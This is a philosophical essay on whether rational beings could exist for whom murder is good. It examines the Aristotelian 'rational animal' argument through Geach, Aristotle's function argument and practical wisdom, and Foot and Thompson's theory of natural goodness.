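# Could there be rational beings for whom murder is good? The argument from Aristotle's "rational animal"

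## The argument that murder could not be good for any rational being

Aristotle held that a human being lives well by living as the kind of creature a human being is. His modern followers base their ethics on two ideas about living things. The first is that every living thing has an *essence*, or nature, which makes it the kind of thing it is and without which it could not exist. The second is that its nature directs it towards certain activities and states, such as growth and reproduction, which are its *natural ends* (Greek *telos*, plural *telē*). Whatever helps a creature towards its natural ends is good for it, and whatever keeps it from them is bad for it. So it is good for a dog to eat, drink, reproduce and have working senses. For humans, Aristotelians usually add the wellbeing of one's family, friends and neighbours, along with the virtues, which are settled dispositions, such as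 courage and justice, that make a person good at living a human life.

Ethics of this sort is more like medicine than a code of law. Enric Gel (2026) uses this comparison to defend it in *Objectively Wrong!*, arguing that whether an act is good for a person depends on human nature, not on anyone's opinion, just as the healthiness of a food does. Aristotle, whom Gel quotes, also saw that what is wholesome or good is different for human beings and for fishes, and that no single wisdom covers the good of every animal, just as no single medicine does. This is *kind-relative goodness*, the view that what is good for a creature depends on the kind of creature it is.

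The view is harmless when applied to fishes, but it causes trouble when applied to other creatures that can reason. In *Aristotelian Relativism* (2011), a short post on a philosophy blog, Analytic Scholastic points out that natural selection produced human beings and might have produced evil counterparts to them, "anti-humans", whose natural ends are all the opposite of ours. Protecting other people fulfils a human being, whereas murder would fulfil an anti-human, and so perhaps would rape, genocide and the torture of children. Anti-humans would still be *rational animals*, meaning living, sensing creatures that can act for reasons and ask whether those reasons are good ones. Condemning one of them for murder would then be like giving a fish medical treatment because it doesn't breathe air.

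The blogger calls this result "Aristotelian Relativism". Unlike cultural relativism, it makes goodness objective, though not the same for all rational beings. An anti-human who thought murder was bad for anti-humans would be wrong, and no vote or change of custom among anti-humans could make that opinion true.

Others have reached the same objection in different ways. Bob Ross (2024), a contributor to an online philosophy forum, asked in *Devil Species Rejoinder to Aristotelian Ethics* whether a rational species with a nature opposed to justice would be good exactly when it was unjust and egoistic. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015), in *Natural law and participation in God*, compared the worry to an old question for people who base morality on God's commands: what if God commanded something nasty? The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, in a passage that Gel quotes, uses the objection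 against atheists. He argues that if evolution were run again, creatures with very different values might appear, and he asks by what right we call our morality the objective one.

### Why "good" needs a noun

In *Good and Evil*, the British philosopher Peter Geach (1956) argued that "good" and "bad" are always attributive adjectives, which have no complete sense until a noun supplies the standard. "Big" is also attributive, since a big flea is a flea but not a big animal. "Red" is what Geach called predicative, since a red car is a car and is red. Two people could therefore establish that a distant object is a red car by pooling what they know, even if one is colour-blind and sees only that it is a car, while the other sees only that it is red. Nobody can find out that something is a good car by learning from one person that it is a car and from another that it is good. Geach's argument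 gives a reason to doubt that murder is simply bad, whatever anyone's nature happens to be.

The standard for "good" varies with the kind of thing being judged, but that does not make the word ambiguous or its use a matter of taste. Geach compares it with "the square of". There is no one number by which to multiply every number to get its square, yet the expression has one meaning, and each number has a fixed square. Similarly, different features make a knife good and a stomach good, but each kind has a settled standard. Geach was happy to speak of a good burglar or a good cut-throat as plain description, without approval. A good cut-throat is normally a bad man, but if there were anti-humans, a good cut-throat might well be a good anti-human.

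This only partly helps the objector. Peters (2026), in *Geach Is Right, but God Is Good*, accepts the thesis but stresses that it is an observation about logic and language, and that Geach offered little or no metaphysics to explain it. The grammar of "good" alone does not show that nature contains kinds with standards built into them. Geach admitted that passing from "man" to "good man" is much harder than passing from "hygrometer" to "good hygrometer". He thought the difficulty could be overcome, but he did not try to spell out in the same paper what makes a human action good.

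Analytic Scholastic's *Geach on Good and Evil* (2016) lists some uses of "good" and "bad" that do not seem to fit Geach's account. People say that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, which compares across kinds. They say that a dog is good for its owner, although it may be maimed, disobedient and not a good dog. They also say that it is bad that animals suffer needlessly. If that last use is legitimate, then it could be bad that anti-humans exist, and bad each time one of them kills, even though the killing is good for the killer. Geach rejected this last use. He wrote that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted divine worship, but that it is senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad *event*.

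The blogger's argument seems stronger to me here, because nearly everyone understands the sentence about animals, and the way "big" works is only weak evidence that the sentence is nonsense.

The way "big" works is not enough to show that the sentence about animals is nonsense, since nearly everyone understands it. But the anti-human objection holds whether or not the sentence makes sense. On the Aristotelian account, a creature's reasons for acting come from its own good, so an anti-human could agree that the world would be better without its kind and still have no reason of its own to stop.

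### The reply from the rational animal

The 2011 post offers three ways out. A theist can say that God, whose nature is the ground of goodness, rules such species out. Someone without that belief can bite the bullet and accept that murder would be good for anti-humans, however horrible it looks from where humans stand. The blogger finds "maybe more satisfying" a reply that needs neither God nor the bullet, and it comes to four premises and a conclusion:

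1. A creature's natural ends, which its essence fixes, determine what is good for it.
2. The essence of a rational animal is its rationality, and not its purely biological properties.
3. Rationality fixes the same virtues and goods wherever it occurs.
4. Those virtues exclude murder, rape and torture.
5. Therefore no rational animal could exist for which murder, rape or torture is good, and anti-humans are impossible.

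The reasoning is valid. An anti-human would be a rational being that murder fulfils. Because it could reason, its essence would be rationality, and its good would follow from that essence. But rationality brings the same virtues to every being that has it, and those virtues exclude murder, so murder would be bad for an anti-human. The idea of an anti-human therefore contradicts itself.

The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that rationality fixes the same virtues everywhere, and the blogger doesn't argue for it. The post says that the conclusion holds *if* Aristotle's derivation of the natural ends of rational animals is correct, and leaves the derivation to Aristotle, who reasoned from the activity distinctive of human beings to the human good. Bob Ross had the same idea in 2024, that the nature of rationality might itself require justice, but reported failing to find a good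 argument for it. One reply on the forum was that prudence and courage would be virtues even in a devil species, because a rash or cowardly schemer will not get far. That is plausible and gives the premise some support, but a competent murderer can use both virtues, so a defender of the argument must also show that reason requires justice, or something like it.

The premises about essence also fit together poorly. The case for tying a creature's good to its natural ends draws on examples like the dog, whose ends are entirely biological, but the argument about human beings considers only their rationality. If both parts of "rational animal" shape our good, an anti-human would share only the rational part with us, and its animal part might pull it towards killing. A defender of the argument has to show that reason takes priority whenever the two conflict. Gel sketches a position of this sort,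 on which rationality brings superior goods, but he does not choose between it and accepting that murder could be good for some rational beings. He thinks accepting this is consistent but troubling, and the appeal to reason is less troubling but harder to reconcile with a purely natural world.

### Bad for any human, bad for any rational animal

The conclusion that anti-humans are impossible is a claim of *metaphysical necessity*, meaning that there could not have been any, however things had turned out. One participant in the forum discussion doubted that human-level intelligence would ever evolve in a species without social ancestors. That may be right, but it would show only that anti-humans are unlikely, not that they are impossible. Pruss better illustrates the strength required in the comments under his 2015 post, where he compares a murderous rational nature to a water molecule with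 three hydrogen atoms. There could be no such molecule, because nothing with three hydrogen atoms would be water.

Two claims of this strength are easy to confuse. Let *Hx* mean that *x* is human, *Rx* that *x* is a rational animal, and *Bx* that murder, rape and torture are bad for *x*. The box □ means "necessarily" and ∀x means "for every *x*".

- The human claim: □∀x(Hx → Bx). Necessarily, the practices are bad for any human.
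- The rational-animal claim: □∀x(Rx → Bx). Necessarily, the practices are bad for any rational animal.

If human beings are necessarily rational animals, the rational-animal claim implies the human claim, but the human claim does not imply the rational-animal claim. In a possible world with human beings and one anti-human, murder would be bad for every human, as it is in every other world, so the human claim would hold. But the anti-human would be a rational animal for which murder is not bad, so the rational-animal claim would be false. In symbols, the objector asserts ◇∃x(Rx ∧ ¬Bx), "possibly, there is a rational animal for which the practices are not bad", which is consistent with the human claim.

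The Aristotelian relativist can sincerely agree that murder is necessarily bad for human beings, since this follows from the relativist's own principles. If human nature makes murder bad for us, and nothing could be human without that nature, then no human being in any possible world thrives on murder. It also follows that none of us could have been an anti-human. On the Aristotelian account, the claim that we might have evolved to thrive on murder can mean at most that other creatures might have evolved in our place.

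The 2011 post starts from the idea that some ethical truths are necessary, and its example is that people who torture small children for no further reason always do wrong. Anti-humans threaten this example only if "people" means rational beings in general rather than human beings. But then the example is already the rational-animal claim, and a relativist will want to know why anyone should accept it. Much of the shock of the objection probably comes from switching between the two meanings of "people".

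Some philosophers accept the claim about humans without the claim about all rational beings. Gel quotes Edward Feser, a Catholic philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, who holds that torturing babies for fun cannot possibly be good for humans, given their nature, but that God could perhaps make creatures of some other kind for which it would be good. Gel suggests that "parents ought to care for their offspring" is short for "human parents ought to care for their offspring", and that we leave out "human" because we have never met any other rational parents. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, lists Philippa Foot and Rosalind Hursthouse, two of the best-known modern Aristotelians, among those who call their view species-relative. He adds that an Aristotelian who extends the human norms to every rational agent, by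 removing whatever is peculiar to our species, has adopted the ethics of Immanuel Kant, who derived morality from reason itself. This objection is about whether the view should be called Aristotelian, which matters little if the rational-animal claim is true.

### What it would mean to find murder good

"No rational being could find murder good" sounds like one claim, but people use it for at least these:

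- Murder cannot be good for a rational being.
- No rational being can correctly judge that murder is good for it.
- No rational being can judge that murder is good at all.

Human history refutes the last of these. Craig, as Gel quotes him, gives the Holocaust as an example of an act that was wrong even though the Nazis, who could reason, thought it right. Geach's essay helps explain how such judgements are possible. He accepts the medieval maxim that whatever anyone wants, they want under the aspect of something good. A man who kills for an inheritance sees the money as something good in the killing. He may be badly wrong about his own good, as Aristotelians say he is, but he has still made the judgement.

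A correct judgement is a true one, so if murder cannot be good for any rational being, no rational being can correctly judge that murder is good for itself. But if anti-humans are possible, a human being could correctly judge that murder would be good for one of them, without approving of any killing or being tempted to murder.

This affects what would count as evidence. Suppose explorers found a civilisation of clever aliens who killed their neighbours for profit, praised one another for it and felt no remorse. They would be another counterexample to the claim that no rational being can judge murder good. But murder might still not be good for them, because Aristotle distinguishes what is really good for a creature from what merely seems good to it, and a whole species might be wrong about its own good. Even if every rational species in the universe condemned murder, that would not show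 that murder could not be good for any rational being. They might all condemn it because their natures happened to be alike, and a different nature would still be possible.

### Murder without the condemnation

The definition of "murder" can settle the argument by itself if, as Pruss (2016) holds in *Murder and injustice*, only wrongful intentional killings are murders. Pruss adds that not all such killings are murders. For example, a man who breaks a vow of non-violence by killing an enemy in a just war acts wrongly but does not commit murder. Pruss comes to think that murder is a killing that does the victim a particular kind of injustice, but he finds that kind hard to specify without circularity.

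On the Aristotelian account, an act is wrong for a creature because it is bad for that creature. If murder means wrongful killing, then a creature for which killing its neighbours was good would not be committing murder when it killed them. "Murder cannot be good for any rational being" would be true by definition, but that would not rule out the anti-humans. The objector need only drop the word "murder" and ask instead whether killing a neighbour to get his goats could be good for a rational being.

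The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe saw the same danger in a different debate. *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder* (Stuchlik 2024) reconstructs her theory from her published work and unpublished papers. She argued that if "murder" simply meant impermissible killing, the commandment against it would mean only "Thou shalt not kill human beings in cases where thou shalt not". Nobody could then argue that an act is wrong *because* it is murder, since they would first have to show that it is wrong. Adultery doesn't raise this problem, because its definition (sex between a married person and someone other than their spouse) doesn't include wrongness. Anscombe proposed the intentional killing of the innocent as the central case of murder.

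That is a great improvement, but it is not quite what the anti-human argument needs, which is a description that does not rely on the idea of justice. For Anscombe, guilt remains part of the concept of murder. And in war, on her account, people lose their innocence by taking part in an objectively unjust proceeding, such as an unjust attack, so "innocent" still depends on the idea of justice. The argument should instead define murder as deliberately killing, for gain, a member of one's own community who has harmed nobody and threatens nobody. It should define rape as forcing sex on a member of the community who resists, and torture as inflicting severe pain on a helpless member for enjoyment. Gel mentions that the philosopher Michael Ruse took similar care when he imagined extraterrestrials who saw nothing immoral in acts *physically indistinguishable* from what we call rape.

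The descriptions have to be narrow as well as neutral. "Killing" alone would be too broad, because most people think that a soldier in a just war or a police officer facing a gunman may kill, and a rational species that permitted this would not be a species of anti-humans. With narrow, neutral descriptions, the premise that the virtues exclude the three practices is no longer a claim about the meanings of words. Anyone who defends it has to explain what is missing in a creature that reasons clearly, plans well, keeps its nerve, and thrives on the death of a neighbour who never harmed it.

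## How Aristotle gets from reason to the virtues

The blogger's reply to the anti-humans relies on Aristotle for its hardest step, the claim that reason brings the same virtues wherever it occurs. Aristotle goes from reason to the virtues in two stages. In book I of his *Nicomachean Ethics* (W. D. Ross's translation, 1999 edition), he argues that a human being lives well by reasoning well and acting on it. He explains why someone who does that will also be just and brave only later, when he discusses practical wisdom and life in a city. Critics have mostly attacked the first stage, but an anti-human could accept it and still dispute the second.

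### The function argument

People want some things for the sake of other things, as a musician wants a flute in order to play it. Aristotle reasons that the chief good would be something we want only for itself and for whose sake we want everything else. Everyone calls this happiness (*eudaimonia*, which covers living well and doing well), but he admits that calling it that is a platitude until someone says what happiness is. So he looks for the *function* (*ergon*, literally "work") of a human being, meaning the activity characteristic of human beings.

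1. If a thing has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. The good of a flute-player, as a flute-player, is to play well.
2. Human beings have a function.
3. Their function is something peculiar to them. It cannot be taking nourishment and growing, which plants do too, or perceiving, which horses and oxen do too. What remains is an active life of the part of the soul that has reason.
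4. A good thing of some kind has the same function as any other thing of that kind, but performs it well. A lyre-player plays the lyre, and a good lyre-player plays it well.
5. Performing a function well means performing it in accordance with the excellence (*aretē*, usually translated "virtue") that belongs to it.
6. So the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

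Aristotle supports the second step with questions instead of an argument. He asks whether a carpenter and a tanner could have functions and a human being none, and whether an eye, a hand and a foot could have them but not the whole person. The comparison with craftsmen gives little support, because being human is not a trade that anyone takes up. The comparison with organs gives more. A whole need not have what its parts have, but nobody can say what an eye is for without mentioning the animal that uses it to see, find food and avoid danger. If organs have functions, it is because they serve some activity of the whole animal.

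Henchey (2016), in *Happiness as a Natural and Ethical Goal in Aristotle*, argues that for Aristotle this activity, even in other animals, is aimed at the best quality of life open to the organism's kind. An ox's digestion, for example, serves its perception and not the other way round. A modern biologist would probably say instead that the activity is surviving and leaving offspring, which would make a poor foundation for ethics. On Henchey's reading, the function argument applies to human beings a rule that Aristotle applied to every living thing.

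The third step raises a problem if there is a second rational species. Aristotle rules out growth as the human function because plants share it, and perception because horses do. Anti-humans would share reasoning with us, so the same rule would exclude reasoning too, and the human function would be something narrower that only humans do. We could avoid this by reading "peculiar" as peculiar among the plants and animals Aristotle knew, or by taking the rule to be that we choose the highest activity a creature is capable of. Aristotle thought that no other animal reasons, so he never had to say which he meant. Anyone who wants the argument to cover every rational animal has to choose an interpretation.

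The conclusion also claims less than the English word "virtue" suggests. "Virtue" here means excellence, which a horse can have too. Aristotle says in book II that a horse's excellence makes it good at running, carrying its rider and facing an enemy. So far he has shown at most that a good human life is one of reasoning well and acting on it. He has not shown that reasoning well makes anybody just, so an anti-human philosopher could give almost the same argument about anti-humans.

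### Making fire and killing for fun

The British philosopher Bernard Williams objected to the idea that what is peculiar to a creature sets the standard for its life. In *Morality* (1972) he pointed out that human beings are also peculiar in making fire, having sex regardless of the season, ruining their environment and killing things for fun. A morality built on killing for fun would be close to that of the anti-humans. He did not think reason was a safer choice. Kindness requires knowing that other people have feelings like one's own, but so does cruelty, since a torturer has to know that the victim is suffering.

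Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who works on Kant and Aristotle, answers that this is the wrong idea of a function. In *Aristotle's Function Argument* (2008), she takes a thing's function to be how it does whatever it does, rather than something only it can do. Human beings do everything on Williams's list by choosing to do it, for reasons, so reason shapes every item on the list rather than being another item on it.

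Jennifer Whiting, in *Aristotle's Function Argument: A Defense* (1988), replies that Aristotle is looking for what is essential to human beings, not just anything peculiar to them. This distinction became standard in logic. Porphyry's *Isagoge*, an introduction to logic from the third century AD, gives "rational" as the difference that marks off the human species and "able to laugh" as a mere property, which on Porphyry's view only humans have but which doesn't make them human. Whiting adds that a creature's essence determines what benefits it, whatever it wants, so performing our function well is good *for* us and not merely admirable.

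These replies handle the example of making fire better than the example of killing. If reason is the way in which human beings do everything, a man who carefully plans his neighbour's death is also using reason, and Korsgaard needs a further account of why he uses it badly. Her account starts from what it takes to be an agent at all and depends little on facts about our species. Whiting ties a being's good so closely to its essence that her reply depends on what the essence contains, and anti-humans have an essence too.

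Henchey reports that Williams also thought it was no longer plausible that human beings have a goal set by nature. Alasdair MacIntyre, who otherwise has much sympathy for Aristotle, agreed and proposed to ground the virtues in traditions and social roles. Julia Annas and Martha Nussbaum defend Aristotle by denying that his ethics ever rested on his biology. Nussbaum reads Aristotle as working more like the political philosopher John Rawls, adjusting principles and considered judgements until they fit each other.

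That may save Aristotle from his outdated science, but it can't be part of the reply to the anti-humans. If the human good doesn't come from the human essence, then we can't learn what is good for a rational animal from its essence. Henchey keeps the link between biology and ethics that the reply needs, but the objection then applies again.

*A Problem With Aristotle's Ethical Essentialism* makes the opposite complaint, that Aristotle judges conduct by what is distinctive of human beings when he should judge it by their whole nature. This is a sensible correction to human ethics, because food, sleep and health matter to a good life even though horses need them too. But if a creature's whole biology counts, so does the anti-humans' taste for murder, which the objector placed in their biology.

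### Where the phrase "rational animal" comes from

According to Christian Kietzmann's *Aristotle on the Definition of What It Is to Be Human* (2019), Aristotle repeatedly treats rationality as the crucial difference between humans and other animals, but nowhere defines the human essence in these terms. His elimination of growth and perception does seem to lead toward defining humans as animals with reason. García Peña's *Animal racional*, a short history of that definition, traces the idea that reason sets human beings apart to Plato and Aristotle.

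Robert Howton, in a review of *Aristotle's Anthropology*, which includes Kietzmann's chapter, explains why Kietzmann thinks this is no accident. The best candidate for a definition is a sentence in the *Politics* where Aristotle says that humans are the only animals with *logos*, a word that can mean reason. Kietzmann takes it to mean speech there, because Aristotle contrasts it with the voice of other animals.

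Kietzmann's deeper argument rests on how Aristotle divides the sciences. A definition uses the terms of a single science. Animals belong to the study of nature, which deals with changeable, material things, but intellect is divine and to some extent exempt from change, so it belongs to theology. A definition that joined the two would use the terms of two sciences, so on Kietzmann's reading human beings cannot have a complete definition. Howton doubts that Aristotle would accept this, because Aristotle thinks that a human being is one thing and that a definition should explain what makes a thing one. Even so, the premise that the essence of a rational animal is its rationality has less support in Aristotle's texts than the 2011 blog post suggests.

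The phrase "rational animal" owes much to later logicians. Medieval textbooks turned a passage of Porphyry into a diagram that divides substances step by step until it reaches the human species. According to *Porphyrian Tree*, an encyclopedia article on the diagram, Porphyry followed the Stoics in treating "rational animal" as a genus, a class that contains more than one species. The Stoics believed in another kind of rational being, which lived forever and had a body of thin air, so defining human beings took an extra word. Commentary printed with the *Organon*, Aristotle's collected logical works, defines man as a rational *mortal* animal.

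So the tradition that handed down the phrase allowed for several kinds of rational animal, and this weakens the reply to the anti-humans. Horses and fishes both belong to the genus "animal", yet on Aristotle's account they have different goods. If "rational animal" is also a genus, humans and anti-humans need not have the same good just because they both belong to it. A defender of the reply has to show why the genus "rational animal" fixes the good of all its members when the genus "animal" does not.

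### Practical wisdom and the sense of justice

Aristotle's shortest argument against murder is in book II of the *Ethics*. He holds that most virtues lie in a mean, so that a brave person feels neither too much fear nor too little. But some things have no right amount. He says the names of adultery, theft and murder already imply badness, and nobody can commit adultery well by choosing the right woman and the right time. This rules out a right amount of murder, but the anti-human's defender can still describe the same killings without using the word "murder".

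Aristotle makes his serious attempt in book VI, with practical wisdom (*phronēsis*), which he defines as a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to what is good or bad for human beings. He distinguishes it from cleverness, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. A wicked man can calculate correctly and get what he aimed at, yet bring a great evil on himself. He lacks a true view of the right end to aim at, which Aristotle thinks only good people have, because wickedness deceives us about the starting points of action. Aristotle concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good, and adds that anyone who has practical wisdom will have all the other virtues too.

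This claim would support the reply. If no creature reasons fully well about action without practical wisdom, and practical wisdom brings justice with it, then reasoning well requires justice. But for Aristotle the true view of the end comes from virtue, which makes us aim at the right end, while practical wisdom makes us take the right means. He defines virtue in turn as a mean that reason determines, as a practically wise person would determine it. Virtue and practical wisdom therefore depend on each other, and a person with neither could not acquire them by argument alone.

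Aristotle says openly that he wants students who already have good habits. He says that someone who was brought up well has the starting points for ethics, or can easily get them, without first needing the reasons for them.

Aristotle can reasonably tell a human student from a decent home that we get our starting points from our upbringing, but anti-humans would get theirs the same way. They could even keep the distinction between wisdom and cleverness, calling an anti-human wise for killing at the right time and for the right reasons, and merely clever for using the same skill to protect a neighbour. Aristotle would answer that their starting points are false. But his definition of practical wisdom refers to human goods, and in the passage about men and fishes he concludes that what is wise is the same for all, while what is *practically* wise differs. He also observes that people ascribe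 practical wisdom even to some of the lower animals, because those animals show foresight about their own lives.

In the *Politics* (Benjamin Jowett's translation, 1999 edition), Aristotle argues from speech instead. Other animals use their voices to signal pleasure and pain to one another. Speech enables human beings to set out what is expedient and inexpedient, and therefore also what is just and unjust. Only human beings have a sense of such things, and the association of creatures with this sense makes a family and a state. Anyone who cannot live in society, or is too self-sufficient to need it, must be a beast or a god.

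Aristotle moves quickly from discussing benefit to discussing justice, but the step is defensible. Creatures who live together and can discuss what benefits them will soon have to discuss who gets what and who may do what to whom, which are questions of justice. A community in which anyone might kill anyone for his property would not last long. This is probably the most useful argument in Aristotle for someone who thinks anti-humans are impossible, because it counts directly against a society whose members all prey on one another.

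But having a sense of justice doesn't make a creature just. Aristotle says in the same chapter that human beings without law and justice are the worst of all animals, because they can turn weapons meant for intelligence and virtue to the worst ends. The argument also depends on living together, which bees also do, though less fully than we do in his view. A rational animal that lived alone, as tigers do, would have little use for a sense of justice. And a community can keep good order among those it counts as members while allowing them to do anything to those it doesn't.

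### Gods without justice

Aristotle believed in rational beings who have no use for justice. In book X of the *Ethics* he argues that the best life is one of contemplation, the exercise of the intellect on truth for its own sake, and that contemplation is the only activity that suits the gods. He thinks it absurd to picture them making contracts and returning deposits. They face no dangers that would call for courage, have nobody to give money to, and have no bad appetites for temperance to restrain. In book VII he says that a god, like a brute, has neither virtue nor vice, because a god's state is higher than virtue.

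Human beings are different because they have bodies and live with one another. We do just and brave acts in relation to other people, and virtue of character is closely connected with the passions and seems in some respects to arise from the body. Such virtues belong to what Aristotle calls our composite nature, which joins intellect to a living body. Yet when he praises contemplation, he also says that reason more than anything else is the human being.

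This is a problem for the reply to the anti-humans, whether or not the essence of a rational animal includes its animal half. If the essence is rationality alone, as in the 2011 post, it does not bring justice, because Aristotle's gods have reason in the highest degree and do no just acts. If the essence includes the animal half, justice and courage can arise because the animal has fears, appetites and neighbours, but that half varies from one species to another.

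Aristotle's account of the mean fits the same pattern. If ten pounds of food is too much for someone and two pounds too little, a trainer will not automatically order six, which may be too little for the wrestler Milo and too much for a beginner. The right amount is *relative to us*. Aristotle is comparing individual humans, but a species with quite different appetites would presumably need its own standard for the right amount.

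The gods give the relativist only limited support, because they do neither just nor unjust acts. They are evidence that a rational being can lack the virtue of justice, but not that injustice could be a virtue for it. Anti-humans would also be animals with appetites to manage, so they would need some form of temperance as well as the courage that even a devil species needs. Kathi Beier, whose view Howton reports, thinks that only human beings can be virtuous in the strict sense, because only they are both animal-like and god-like. Howton doubts this, since he sees nothing to stop simpler natures from having virtuous dispositions that match their complexity. Anti-humans would be as animal-like and god-like as we are, so they would qualify for virtues even on Beier's view, but that doesn't settle which dispositions their virtues would be.

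A defender might start from the intellect's own good instead. If contemplation is the highest good for anything that can reason, murder could at best be a minor good for an anti-human, and perhaps a distraction. Aristotle says that we fight for the sake of peace and that nobody chooses war for its own sake. He adds that a man who made enemies of his friends in order to bring about slaughter would seem utterly murderous. But killing a rich uncle for an inheritance may serve leisure just as well as peace does, and an anti-human philosopher could do so and still have plenty of time to contemplate.

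Nora Kreft's chapter in the same collection, as Howton describes it, links intellect more closely to concern for others. She argues that for Aristotle we must share intellect in order to exercise it, and that the friends with whom we share it value one another for their own sakes. If so, any creature that reasons fully has to care about somebody else. But Howton notes that she leaves open why exercising intellect should require sharing it. Aristotle also says that a philosopher can contemplate alone, though perhaps better with fellow-workers. Friends of this kind are also few, and a creature's neighbour need not be one of them.

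Comay del Junco (2020) argues in *Aristotle's Cosmological Ethics* that although being good means something different for each species, Aristotle can still rank species by how closely each, in its own way, approximates the prime mover, the purely intellectual principle that serves as god in his philosophy. An Aristotelian could then say that anti-humans were a worse kind of creature than human beings, which kind-relative goodness alone doesn't allow. But because the prime mover only thinks, a murderous species that excelled at astronomy might rank rather high. A low rank also would not change what was good for anti-humans, just as grass is good for oxen even though oxen rank below us.

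### Slavery and the exposure of infants

Aristotle himself applied his method to how some people may treat others. In book I of the *Politics* he argues that some people are slaves by nature. In his view, they share in reason enough to apprehend it but not to have it, they differ from other people as the body differs from the soul or a beast from a man, and it is better for them to have a master. He calls a slave a living possession and an instrument, and describes the just way of acquiring slaves as a kind of hunting or war. His reasoning resembles the function argument, since he works out what a thing is by nature and infers from this what is good for it.

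Aristotle knew that other people thought slavery contrary to nature and unjust, and he conceded that captives in an unjust war may not be slaves by nature. He also admitted that nature aims to give slaves and free people different bodies but often fails, and that nobody can see the beauty of a soul. None of this led him to doubt that natural slaves existed.

Aristotle's defenders can fairly say that there are no natural slaves, so his principles, correctly applied, do not justify enslaving anyone. His factual mistake need not undermine those principles, just as a doctor with false beliefs about the liver may still be right that health is good. But the principles still imply that if some creatures did have only the share of reason he attributes to natural slaves, mastery over them would be just and good for them. Here Aristotle reasons as the relativist does in holding that treatment that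 would wrong a free citizen does not wrong a creature with a different nature.

Aristotle's natural slaves are also human beings, which is a worse problem for the claim that one essence brings one set of virtues. Howton describes a chapter in which Joseph Karbowski reads Aristotle as dividing humanity into freemen, women and natural slaves, each with a psychology suited to a role in the household and the city. On that reading, our political nature affects how reason is distributed within the species. In *The Human Animal*, Trott (2012) argues that Aristotle's human being is wholly part of nature yet never a mere living animal, and warns that separating the rational from the natural will always leave some people reduced to mere animality. That describes well what happens to the slaves in book I of the *Politics*, whether or not Aristotle's principles required it.

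In book VII Aristotle discusses how the legislator can give the city children with the best possible bodies. The Greeks sometimes exposed infants, leaving them outdoors to die, and he wants a law that no deformed child shall live. Where custom forbids exposing healthy children merely to limit the population, he says that couples who have too many should resort to abortion, before sense and life have begun.

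A newborn has harmed nobody and threatens nobody, but it is debatable whether anyone gains from its death and whether it already belongs to the community. Aristotle may have thought it did not belong. He held that murder is always wrong, and he evidently didn't regard exposing a newborn as murder. To condemn exposure, a modern Aristotelian needs a further premise, such as that an infant belongs to a rational kind although it cannot yet reason. The function argument doesn't supply one, because it places the human good in the *activity* of reason, and a newborn has not begun to reason.

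## Goodness as the standard of a life form

Aristotle never fully explained why a creature that reasons well must also be just. His modern followers begin with plants and animals. They argue that calling a person unjust is the same kind of judgement as calling an oak stunted or a wolf lame. If they are right, justice is good in human beings in the way that deep roots are good in oaks, and what is good in some other rational species depends on how that species lives.

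The philosopher Philippa Foot gave this theory its best-known form in her book *Natural Goodness* (2001). She told Voorhoeve (2009), in *The Grammar of Goodness*, that she turned to moral philosophy when news of the concentration camps reached Oxford in 1945. Leading philosophers of the time held that a moral judgement expresses the speaker's attitude. She thought that on that view nobody could say to a Nazi "we are right, and you are wrong" and mean anything of substance. According to Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, Foot first planned to call her book *The Grammar of Goodness*, using "grammar" to mean the logical connections among judgements of a certain class.

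### Judgements that are not statistics

Foot built on the work of Michael Thompson, once her graduate student. In *Apprehending Human Form* (2007), Thompson imagines an expert on jellyfish who finds an odd specimen on a distant reef. Its tentacles are short, and its thin upper part spreads over the rest of it like an umbrella. The expert takes it for a deformed member of a familiar species, the cross jelly. Then she finds the reef full of them, which pollution might explain, but she also finds them on another reef many miles to the south, too far away for the same pollution to have reached. She concludes that they are a new species and names it the umbrella jelly. The first specimen has not changed, but what counted as severe deformity in a cross jelly is normal in an umbrella jelly, and its only defects are a few broken tentacles.

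A monograph on the umbrella jelly contains sentences like "the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles". Thompson calls these *natural historical judgements* and denies that they report what is usually true. Perhaps no population of umbrella jellies has ever averaged 144 tentacles. The monograph also describes how an egg becomes a polyp and then an adult, although almost every egg dies first. If most eggs survived to adulthood, the population would become too large to sustain within a few generations.

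The monograph describes a *life form*, the characteristic way of living of a species. The monograph's sentences explain one another, since the tentacles and the movements of the bell all have a place in how the creature lives. They also supply a standard for individuals. If the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles, an umbrella jelly with 140 lacks something.

Thompson thinks we must refer to a living thing's life form to describe it, not only to evaluate it. His example in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness* is cell division. When a bacterium divides, it reproduces, but when a cell in a condor divides, the condor grows or maintains itself. Nobody could tell which was happening by studying the dividing cell in isolation. So if calling a process "reproduction" already refers to a life form, calling an animal defective introduces nothing more mysterious.

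Foot adds that the relevant features must do something in the creature's life. A peacock needs a colourful tail to get a mate, so a drab peacock has a defect. As far as she knew, the small patch of blue on a blue tit does nothing for the bird, so a blue tit without it would be odd but not defective. The standard is also relative to the species' normal surroundings. A tiger that lacks fierceness is defective even though it may do very well in a zoo.

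### From oak roots to promises

An oak needs deep roots, an owl needs to see at night and a deer needs to be swift. Foot judges how animals treat one another in the same way. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats what the pack has killed but never joins the hunt is defective, even if it is the best-fed wolf in the pack. The philosopher of religion John Hare disagrees. According to a summary of his book *God's Command* on the website Moral Apologetics, he doubts that there is a definite answer to how common a trait ought to be within a species, and he thinks that judgements like Foot's fit better with the idea that species have essences.

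Human beings have some needs because of abilities that only they have. Foot says that animals that liked alcohol and had plenty of it would probably drink themselves to death, whereas a person can know what drink does and hold back. People therefore need temperance. Foot thinks that evaluating a drinker's self-control involves the same sort of judgement as evaluating a deer's speed.

Foot's account of justice owes most to her Oxford colleague Elizabeth Anscombe. People often need others to do things that, when the time comes, the others may not want to do. Force works only on those one can overpower, and affection works only on a few. By accepting a promise, one person can bind another's will without force or affection. Anscombe borrowed from Aristotle the idea that something can be necessary because some good depends on it, and in this sense human beings need to keep their promises. Schwartz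 (2017), in *Natural Goodness and Normative Evaluation*, extends this idea to Foot's whole theory, reading her as holding that a feature of an organism is good if some aspect of the organism's life needs it.

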